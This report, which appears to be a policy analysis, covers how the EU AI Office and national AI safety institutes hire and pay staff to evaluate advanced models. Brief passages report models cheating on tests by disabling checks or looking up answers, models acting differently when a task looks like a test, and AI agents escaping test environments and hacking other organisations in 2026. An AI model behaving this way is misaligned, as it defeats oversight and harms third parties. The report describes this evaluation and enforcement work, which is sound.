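# How the EU AI Office and the AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea, Canada and other countries staff their technical work

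## What government testers of AI models do, and whom they need

Since 2023 a growing number of governments have set up bodies to test advanced AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of these bodies are AI safety institutes, which test models or develop methods for testing them and usually have no power to regulate. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It is a directorate of DG CONNECT, a European Commission department, and it enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. All of these bodies need people who can design tests, run them and interpret the results. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them well.

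Nine countries and the EU cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Of the members outside the United Kingdom and the United States, this report covers the EU AI Office and the institutes of Japan, Korea, France, Singapore and Canada.

| Body | Founded | Host | Can it compel companies? |
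|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission (DG CONNECT) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry | No |
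| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No |
| France's INESIA (national institute for AI evaluation and security) | Early 2025 | No legal entity of its own; government secretariats steer a group of existing bodies | No |

An institute with a "No" in the last column can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the AI Office and the UK institute: both evaluate models, but only the AI Office investigates whether companies have broken rules. Language also affects who can take these jobs. Singapore works in English, and Canada in English and French, so both recruit at least partly from the English-speaking job market.

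### One evaluation from start to finish

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. A government might want one because it worries that a new model could help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for testers outside the AI companies, describes much of the work involved, in order. It covers only existing tests that software can grade, which the Network expects newcomers to run first. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards or measuring how much a model helps a human user, which are the parts of the job where specialist knowledge matters most.

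The tester first has to turn the worry into something measurable. The Network advises testers to define in advance the purpose of the test and the "measurement construct", the specific ability the test should capture, and to note what that definition leaves out. In the pathogen example, the construct might be the ability to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. A biologist with laboratory experience has to judge whether lack of that ability is what holds a novice back. A worry about nerve agents needs a chemist, and one about attacks on computer networks needs a security specialist. The law narrows the AI Office's choice of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful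 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

To prepare the test itself, testers usually begin by surveying public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions or tasks, and reading individual items by hand. A benchmark may be "saturated", meaning that the best models all score so highly that it no longer tells them apart. It may also have leaked into the models' training data, in which case the score overstates their ability. If nothing suitable exists, the biologist has to write new questions and a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. A software engineer turns these into code. The Network warns that the wish to automate can distort this step by leading testers to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

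The tester also needs the model, preferably before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model on new material. The depth of access matters in the pathogen example because safeguards may make the model refuse the biologist's questions, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without those safeguards. Testers therefore want a version that does not refuse, or else a specialist in getting round safeguards.

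Access also includes time with the model. The UK institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest access periods that Charnock and colleagues consider exceed 20 working days. Deep access also creates a security problem for the tester. An outsider can work out details of a model's design from next-word probabilities alone, so a government that wants to see more needs information-security staff to protect what it sees.

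Running the test is mostly machine-learning engineering. A model's score depends on how the tester words the prompts, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, and a careless set-up can make a capable model look weak. Engineers therefore try out different settings before the final run, which is called capability elicitation. They must use separate questions for this, because tuning the settings on the final questions would inflate the score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five items for first trials and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. It also recommends small trial runs before the full run and complete logs of inputs and outputs.

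Judging the result takes someone trained in statistics. Suppose the engineers hold back 50 of the biologist's 200 questions for the final run. If the model answers 60% of the 50 correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Another model that scored 70% might be no better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and a biologist has to write and check each one.

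A precise score can still be wrong. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or disabling the checks that would have lowered their scores. Some behave differently when the wording of a task suggests a test. The company that serves the model may be running a degraded version. People have to read transcripts to find these problems, with help from software when there are too many to read. Where another AI model does the grading, people must compare a sample of its marks with their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a joint test of AI agents by members of the Network in 2025, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Testers therefore need people who speak the languages they test in. They also need the biologist again at the end, to judge whether 60% on a troubleshooting test amounts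 to dangerous help, because no statistic can settle that.

The last step is writing the report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. At a minimum, the report should record the model version, the company that served it, the exact code and all the settings, so that a second team can trace the result. It also has to make sense to officials who have never run a model.

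A body can take part in an evaluation without doing all of this. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of three joint tests by the Network. In the agent test, France, Korea and the AI Office all ran models, although the researchers cite the AI Office as an example of an institute that runs tests designed by others. They found no record that Canada ran a model in any of the three tests. Its staff translated and annotated material, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. The researchers caution that the work may have gone unrecorded and that Canada may have chosen its role. Still, a team that annotates and analyses needs different recruits from a team that runs models.

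### The specialists the AI Office is looking for

The European Commission's July recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), gives the most concrete public list of the people such work requires. Three of its four profiles are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The fourth, "Technology Specialist", has ten sub-profiles. The Commission does not link these to the steps of an evaluation, but the skills it lists make a rough match possible.

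| Sub-profile | Some of the skills listed | Where they would mainly come in |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Large language models, AI agents, model training | Running the test |
| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems, AI frameworks and libraries | Writing the code, running the test |
| AI sociotechnical | Experiments and surveys on AI's risks and benefits to society | Tests that involve people |
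| AI security | Protection of model weights, security audits, offensive cyber capability | Secure access, cyber tests |
| AI safety | Model evaluations, adversarial attacks, study of models' inner workings | Building and running tests |
| Technical project management | Coordination of mixed teams | All steps |
| AI audit and compliance | Audits against legal requirements | Judging the result against the law |
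| AI risk areas | Loss of control, cyber, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Choosing the risk, building the test, judging the result |
| AI infrastructure | Specialised chips, computing for training and use of models | Access, running the test |
| Strategic foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, capability trends, economics of AI | Choosing the risk |

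Statisticians have no sub-profile of their own, so statistical skills would have to come from the quantitative analysts, social scientists or machine-learning specialists. Biologists and chemists fit only under "risk areas", where the Commission wants people who combine the subject with an understanding of AI. But the software sub-profile is open to strong general engineers who can show an interest in AI, which suggests that the Commission does not expect to fill every post with people who already work in the field.

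The recruits would go mainly to two of the AI Office's units, "AI Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety". The AI Safety unit assesses the most advanced models. Besides testing models, the recruits might monitor the market, deal with companies and investigate suspected infringements alongside lawyers.

### What the AI Office can require of companies

In those investigations, the AI Office uses powers it has had since 2 August 2026. The first, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance.

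The second power is to test the model. *Article 92* allows this when the company's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can request. It may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. This goes well beyond the black-box access that outside testers usually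 get.

If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to require measures that reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when those fail, and companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

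The AI Office has so far used the mildest of these powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing.

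### Why a regulator wants its own testers

Companies already test their most advanced models, as the Act requires. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of what the EU expects from developers. Companies that sign the Code must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to another or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The AI Office could in principle do no more than read the resulting reports.

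A company decides what goes into its own report, so it can publish its best runs and leave out the others, and it has a commercial reason to do so. Even an honest company can miss things. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders use different methods and so find dangerous abilities that a company's own tests overlooked. Independent evaluators partly solve these problems, but they usually depend on the company for access to the model. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who probed models risked losing that access or facing legal threats. A regulator that can demand access by law is in a stronger position.

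Even if every report is honest, government testers need people who have run evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do. Somebody has to decide whether that information is reliable, and a reader who has never run an evaluation will struggle to notice that the engineers tuned their prompts on the final questions, or that the model refused half of them. Such a reader would also struggle to assess the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about how an agent got out of a sealed environment.

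The AI Office still does not need to repeat every test. The companies know their models better, and each outside evaluation takes up their staff's time and adds some risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably limit both problems, but the Act makes a compliance evaluation the fallback for when documents are not enough. On this reading, the AI Office needs enough skill to check the companies' work and to redo the tests that a decision depends on. That takes a smaller team than a company's, but it must still include people who know how to work with model weights when a company hands them over.

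## How the AI Office gets its posts, and how many it has

The AI Office cannot decide how many people to hire, because it has no budget of its own. The *Commission Decision of 24.1.2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put the office under the yearly management plan of DG CONNECT, a European Commission department. The office therefore shares staff and money with the department's other work, which includes enforcing the EU's rules for online platforms.

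### From a law to a vacancy

When the Commission proposes a law, it attaches a financial statement estimating how many people and how much money the work will take. The posts can be created only if the EU's yearly budget includes the money for them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on that budget, which must fit under spending ceilings set for seven years, currently 2021 to 2027. DG CONNECT can fill a vacancy only once that money is available.

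The money for officials and external staff comes from different parts of the EU budget. Officials are the EU's permanent civil servants. Each holds a post in the establishment plan, a list of posts that the yearly budget authorises, and is paid from the EU's administrative budget. External staff do not need a post on that list. They include contract agents, who are non-permanent employees on a fixed pay scale, and seconded experts, whom an employer such as a ministry lends to the Commission. The Commission can pay external staff from a spending programme, and for the AI Office it uses Digital Europe, which also funds supercomputing and cybersecurity.

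The 2024 decision fixed this division for the AI Office. Its officials either already worked on AI in DG CONNECT or move from other tasks in the department, which the Commission calls redeployment. Digital Europe's administrative budget pays for the external staff, and the programme's AI budget pays for the Office's operations. The yearly allocation of posts can add officials, but otherwise each official the Office gains comes from another team.

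National governments had doubts about this from the start. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported that the Commission wanted about 100 staff, 80 from outside and 20 transferred from within. Denmark, Finland and Sweden, among other countries, asked how the Commission would redistribute the Digital Europe money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough people. The Commission replied that it was not counting on more money in the budget period ending in 2027.

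### The estimate of November 2025

The financial statement in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, shows most clearly how the AI Office's posts are worked out. One amendment would have the Office supervise AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, whenever the same company makes both the product and the general-purpose model underneath. The Office would also supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. From 2028 it would run a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out new systems under supervision before they sell them.

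The Commission put the staff needed for all this at 53 full-time equivalents (FTE), a unit that stands for one person's full-time work for a year. It expected to find 15 of them inside the AI Office:

- 5 officials
- 5 contract agents with legal and procedural expertise
- 3 contract agents to set up and run the sandbox
- 2 people with IT and administrative profiles

That left 38 FTE to recruit. Two weeks before the proposal came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire another 53 people. The new tasks did need 53 people, but 15 of them already worked there.

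The Commission listed lawyers, administrators and sandbox staff for redeployment, but it did not describe any of the 15 as someone who tests models. It also said its AI staff were already fully occupied with the existing Act, so additional testers would have to come from outside.

The Commission budgeted the following amounts, in millions of euros:

| What the money pays for | Source | 2026 | 2027 |
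|---|---|---|---|
| 5 officials | EU administrative budget | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| 48 external staff | Digital Europe, support expenditure (line 02 01 30 01) | 2.429 | 4.858 |
| Other administrative costs | Both of the above | 0.238 | 1.450 |
| Operations | Digital Europe, artificial intelligence (line 02 04 03) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | | 4.107 | 7.748 |

The figure for external staff doubles in 2027 because the Commission budgeted for only six months of their work in 2026. It evidently expected them to start around mid-2026.

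The Commission planned to fund these posts by moving money within the Digital Europe programme, without new money from the member states. For 2026, it planned to shift funds within the programme's administrative budget. For 2027, it planned to take the money from the programme's AI budget line, which would leave somewhat less for AI projects, and to request the transfer during negotiations on the 2027 budget.

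The statement is inconsistent about how many of the 48 external staff are new. Its staffing table lists 38 new people and 10 whom the Office already employs, but a footnote describes all 48 (43 contract agents and 5 seconded experts) as "additional" to the staffing level agreed for 2026. If the footnote were right, the Office would gain ten more people than the Commission announced. The main text gives 38 throughout, so that is the safer number.

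### Why the new posts go to contract agents

The 2027 amounts are €4.858 million for 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each, and €0.94 million for 5 officials, or €188,000 each. These per-person figures must be planning averages, not salaries, because the Commission wrote the statement before it knew whom it would hire. Part of the difference probably reflects the higher grades that officials can reach.

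If all 48 external staff were officials, they would cost about €9 million a year. The €4.858 million would pay for only 25 officials, so a manager with a fixed budget has a reason to prefer contract agents.

The AI Office probably relies on contract agents less because of cost than because it cannot use programme money for establishment-plan posts. In the statement's staffing table, the Commission marked the option of paying for such posts from a programme's budget line as not applicable. Even if DG CONNECT were willing to pay €188,000 a head, it could not use Digital Europe money. It would have to win new posts in the yearly budget or take officials from its other teams. Contract agents are the only staff the AI Office can add in large numbers with the money available to it. All 38 new posts in the statement are for external staff, and the July 2026 recruitment call is for contract agents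 only.

One drawback is that most of the newly hired experts hold temporary posts, and the money for those posts depends on a transfer that the Commission has to arrange again when a budget period ends.

### How many people work there

Published figures for the size of the AI Office range from 36 to 160, and some of them are plans. When the Commission presented the Office's structure in May 2024, it raised the planned size from about 100 to more than 140. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that this many people would be at work on the opening day, 16 June. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* treated the figure as an expectation, which proved more accurate. Six months after the opening, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted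 about 85 staff in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) and complained that only about 30 of them were implementing the Act.

The figures for 2025 come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports newer figures, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave in mid-2026 in reply to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Two articles about the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 give the size of the teams responsible for it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts the unit that evaluates models. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from the Cypriot newspaper Politis, gives the combined size of that unit and the regulation and compliance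 unit. The last figure is from a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

| Date | Whole AI Office | The two enforcement units (A.2 and A.3) | AI Safety unit (A.3) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 (plan) | – | – | Kroet |
| May 2024 | more than 140 (plan) | – | – | Agence Europe |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 people working on the Act, units not given | – | Voss |
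| Autumn 2025 | more than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | – | – | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | – | more than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | – | 36 | Stan |
| About 1 August 2026 | – | 71 | – | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | – | – | about 40 | Uuk |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the columns are kept apart. The two enforcement units had 71 people when the whole Office had more than 140, so only about half of the staff worked on enforcing the Act. Of those 71, 36 were in the safety unit, which leaves 35 for regulation and compliance. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a web page on the Office's structure, lists four other units, which deal with robotics and research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

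Some quoted figures are also out of date. The same web page still gave "more than 125 staff" after a revision in May 2026 or later, though that number dates from the previous autumn or earlier.

The Office took much longer to fill its planned posts than the Commission had suggested. It reached the 140 staff planned in May 2024 about two years later. Transformer's figures imply a target of about 160 by the end of 2025, and Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" makes it unlikely that the Office had reached that target by mid-2026. Some of the delay was in filling senior posts. In autumn 2025 the AI Safety unit still had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser.

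The figures for the safety unit are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen gave more than 40 people, Stan gave 36 a few weeks later, and the New York Times gave about 40 in September. Some people may have left in between. Transformer found at least two who moved from the AI Office to the UK institute during 2025. Virkkunen may also have counted seconded experts or trainees whom others left out. None of the three explained who was counted, so the figures support only a range from 36 to a little over 40.

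Not all of the safety unit's staff test models. Virkkunen told the Parliament that a majority have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". If the unit has 40 staff, that could be as few as 21 people. The Office as a whole recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer, but it is unclear how many joined the safety unit or stayed. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for responding to hacking incidents like those of summer 2026, but less so for biological or chemical risks.

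### The 38 new people and the 40 posts for 2027

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The report does not identify the posts, but they are very probably the 38 FTE in the financial statement. The number is the same, and the timing fits because the Commission had budgeted for staff from the middle of 2026. The Parliament and the member states had also reached a political agreement in May on the law behind the statement, and Politis described the AI Office's wider remit as in force by August.

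If so, the 38 extra staff are not mainly for testing the most advanced models. The Commission justified them by the new work on AI systems, such as inspecting documentation and source code, handling complaints and supervising tests in real-world conditions. Some of this work overlaps with model evaluation, and the Commission expects the two to help each other. But the Office gets new tasks along with the extra staff, and none of the 38 are reserved for technical specialists in the statement.

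In its July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission estimated that about 40 contract-agent jobs would open during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. It did not say whether these are in addition to the 38.

The two sets of posts may overlap. Both strengthen enforcement and rely on contract agents, and they are almost the same size. Both also depend on the 2027 budget, in which the Commission had to request the second year's money for the 38. If hiring ran late, as it has before, posts meant for 2026 could reappear as vacancies in 2027.

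However, some hiring was under way outside the call. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertised a contract post in the regulation and compliance unit with a deadline of 17 August, three weeks before the larger call closed. This is consistent with the Office filling the 38 posts during 2026 and wanting another 40 afterwards.

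If the 38 posts and the 40 posts are the same, the two enforcement units would grow from 71 people to about 110. If they are separate, the total would be nearly 150, provided that all 38 join those units and none was already counted in the 71. Both totals assume that nobody leaves. Until the Commission says whether the posts are the same, it would be a mistake to add the figures and report 78 new posts.

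It is also unclear how many of the 40 posts would go to technical staff, because the Commission did not divide them among the call's four profiles.

### Demands for a larger team

In December 2024, Voss asked for over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. The 71 people of summer 2026 are a little over a third of that. He also complained that the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the AI Act in December 2023 and then spread them across the whole Office, including teams for international coordination and AI for societal good.

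His benchmark was the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office's managers, because the Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms a yearly fee to pay for their supervision. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, and the 2025 statement lists no staff paid from fees.

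A second demand followed once enforcement had begun. Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, the Czech website AI Founders reported on 8 September 2026. Its article, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), does not name the unit concerned, but it compares the 160 with a team of 36. Stan gave the same number for the unit that evaluates models, so the request most likely concerns the AI Safety unit alone, which would then more than quadruple. If the request was for the whole Office, 160 would be only slightly more people than it already has, and no more than it had hoped to employ by the end of 2025.

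With 36 officials, AI Founders expects the Office to act selectively and in response to complaints. It thinks routine checks on companies would become realistic if the team grew to even half of 160. Its count leaves out the 35 people in the other enforcement unit, but its point about testing capacity still holds because the safety unit does most of the testing.

At the Commission's average cost of €101,000 a year per contract agent, meeting the demand for 160 people in the safety unit, up from 36, would cost about €12.5 million a year. Meeting the demand for 200 people in the two enforcement units, up from 71, would cost about €13 million. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, so either increase would be substantial for the Office, though small for the EU as a whole. These estimates exclude computing and equipment,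 and they assume that enough qualified people would accept contract agents' pay.

Criticism continued through the autumn. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, in remarks that Uuk summarised in October. The New York Times concluded that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with support from two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stronger oversight of AI.

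There is no known public reply from the Commission to the think tanks' letter. It has answered the general charge by saying that the Office is competent and growing. When the Polish member asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen cited the staff numbers and their technical backgrounds. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT, and that companies would have to provide information and access from August. The Commission had been more guarded in the 2025 statement, when it described staffing as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". Critics dispute even the claim that the Office had enough people for the general-purpose models it already supervised. The Commission has not adopted a target of 160 or 200.

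Whether the AI Office grows in 2027 depends on budgets that the Commission does not control. In the July call, the Commission reserved the right to adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the seven-year framework for 2028 to 2034. The framework affects even people hired in 2027, because a contract starting in the middle of that year would normally run into 2028, after the current Digital Europe programme has ended. As of early December 2026, no decision on the 2027 budget is known to have confirmed the 40 posts. Talks on the seven-year framework were still going on in mid-October, according to The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists who wanted more of that framework's budget for AI investment.

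## What the AI Office can pay

The AI Office cannot negotiate salaries with the technology specialists it wants to hire. They are employed as contract agents, and EU rules set their salaries based on the type of job and years of experience.

### How the EU sets a salary

The type of job determines the function group, and experience determines the grade. Technology specialists belong to Function Group IV, the highest of four. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, uses the same scale, and its pay sheet, *Remuneration* (2025), gives the experience thresholds. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) gives the latest pay table, in force since 1 July 2025.

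| Experience on entry | Grade | Basic monthly pay at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 |

Each grade has seven steps, and staff move up one step every two years. According to the recruitment website euemployment.eu, a candidate who misses a threshold by a month enters at the lower grade, and passing the threshold later, on the job, does not change the grade. According to the European Commission, an AI Office contract runs for one year at first and six at most, which leaves time for two step increases. In grade 14, these raise basic pay by only about 4% in total, from €5,034 to €5,246.

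Pay on the scale rises with years of work, regardless of how scarce someone's skills are. This is awkward in a field as young as AI testing. A 29-year-old who has spent four years building evaluations at an AI company starts at €4,449, the same as someone with one year's experience. Having 17 years of experience raises the starting salary by only 45%.

Basic pay also changes once a year for all staff. *2025 Annual update* (2025), by the staff union Union Syndicale, explains that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, looks at inflation and at the purchasing power of national civil servants in ten member states. The calculation does not include salaries at AI companies. The July 2025 update raised pay by 3%. The next is due at the end of 2026, backdated to July, and Union Syndicale (2026) expected it to be more than 3%.

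### Two worked examples

Basic pay doesn't reliably indicate what a specialist takes home, because the allowances are large and the tax is low. Someone who moves to Belgium for the job usually gets an expatriation allowance of 16% of the total of basic pay, household allowance and child allowances, with a minimum of €714.89 a month. The household allowance is €241.21 plus 2% of basic pay, and parents get €527.06 per child, plus €128.76 for a child below school age.

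Staff contribute 14.1% of their basic pay to their pensions, up from 13.1% before July 2026. They pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax (European Commission, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, 2024). The EU tax rises in bands from 8% to 45%. It does not apply to the family and expatriation allowances, and parents get a further deduction for each child.

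The first example below is a single person with two years' experience. The second has ten years' experience and two children below school age. Both moved to Brussels from another country. The amounts for insurance and tax are estimates.

| Euros a month | Two years' experience, single (grade 13) | Ten years' experience, two children (grade 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | 4,449 | 5,034 |
| Household allowance | – | 342 |
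| Child allowances | – | 1,054 |
| Preschool allowances | – | 258 |
| Expatriation allowance | 715 | 1,029 |
| **Gross pay** | **5,164** | **7,717** |
| Pension contribution | −627 | −710 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | −106 | −121 |
| EU tax | −270 | −130 |
| **Net pay** | **about 4,160** | **about 6,760** |

The single person gets the minimum expatriation allowance because 16% of €4,449 is €3 less than that minimum. Someone who already lives in Belgium would normally get no expatriation allowance and would take home about €3,450 in the first case and €5,730 in the second.

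Most of the gap between the two examples comes from the children. A single expatriate with ten years' experience would take home about €4,690 a month, so the eight extra years add roughly €530 and the family adds another €2,070. The AI Office's offer is therefore most attractive to parents from abroad and least attractive to single people who already live in Brussels, whatever their skills.

Applicants in 2024 heard to expect about €4,000 a month as a junior and €6,500 as an experienced specialist with children. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the Future of Life Institute runs, gave more exact examples for people moving to Belgium:

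- €4,180 with two years' experience and a partner
- €4,670 with more than five years' experience and a partner
- €6,170 for the more experienced person with two children under six

The family in the worked example gets nearly 10% more than the equivalent family in 2024. The junior specialist's figure is about the same as in 2024, but the 2024 specialist had a partner and that figure probably included the household allowance. With that allowance, the junior specialist would now take home about €4,540.

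The AI Office also has much better-paid posts. In November 2024 it advertised for a Lead Scientific Adviser at grade AD13, on the separate scale for officials. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) put the basic salary at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. The current range is €16,523 to €18,695, and a single expatriate at the bottom of that range would take home roughly €13,000. The post required at least 15 years' experience, a level at which a contract agent starts at €5,034.

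### Pay at the UK institute and at AI companies

The UK's AI Security Institute is the AI Office's obvious rival for the same people. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a call for technical candidates, describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks. In 2025, its adverts for research scientists and engineers offered total packages of about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Each package combined an ordinary civil-service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which made up close to half of the total at some levels and has no equivalent at the AI Office.

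AI companies pay far more than either. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more, and in some cases hundreds of millions. It did not separate staff who build models from those who test them, so evaluators could be offered much less.

The table converts these amounts at that autumn's exchange rates, about €1.14 to the pound and €0.85 to the dollar. The UK amounts are after income tax and national insurance but before pension contributions. The company package is shown after an assumed tax of 50%.

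| Job | Gross pay a year | Net pay a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, two years' experience, single | €62,000 | €4,160 |
| AI Office, ten years' experience, single | €70,000 | €4,690 |
| AI Office, ten years' experience, two young children | €93,000 | €6,760 |
| UK institute, bottom of the range (£65,000) | €74,000 | €4,600 |
| UK institute, middle of the range (£105,000) | €120,000 | €6,700 |
| UK institute, top of the range (£145,000) | €165,000 | €8,400 |
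| AI company, package of $1 million | €845,000 | €35,000 |

The real gap with the UK is smaller than the gap in gross pay. Before pension contributions, the single specialist with ten years' experience would have about €5,300 a month in Brussels, while the middle of the UK range comes to €6,700. The EU's cost-of-living index for its staff and pensioners, published in the Official Journal, puts the UK at 123 and Brussels at 100, so €6,700 in the UK is worth about €5,450 at Brussels prices. London is probably more expensive than the UK as a whole, which would close the rest of the gap. The family with two young children is clearly better off in Brussels.

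However, this holds only for the middle of the UK range and for people who get the expatriation allowance. The UK institute's main advantage is that it can decide whom to pay well. It can offer £145,000 to an exceptional engineer with six years' experience, whereas the AI Office has to offer that engineer grade 14. Even at Brussels prices, the UK package would be worth about €6,800 a month, around €1,500 more than the AI Office's on the same basis.

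Low tax helps the AI Office only a little in competing with the companies on pay. A quarter of the million-dollar package, taxed at 50%, would leave almost €9,000 a month, nearly twice what the single specialist with ten years' experience takes home.

### Is pay the main obstacle?

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thinks pay is a serious handicap. He told Transformer that the salaries would be good in any member state and almost any other sector, but that they "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed the rigid pay scales, which leave little room to attract people from the private sector. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay. Many of those who stay, she said, prefer cities such as London, Paris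 or Amsterdam to Brussels, which has less to do with salaries.

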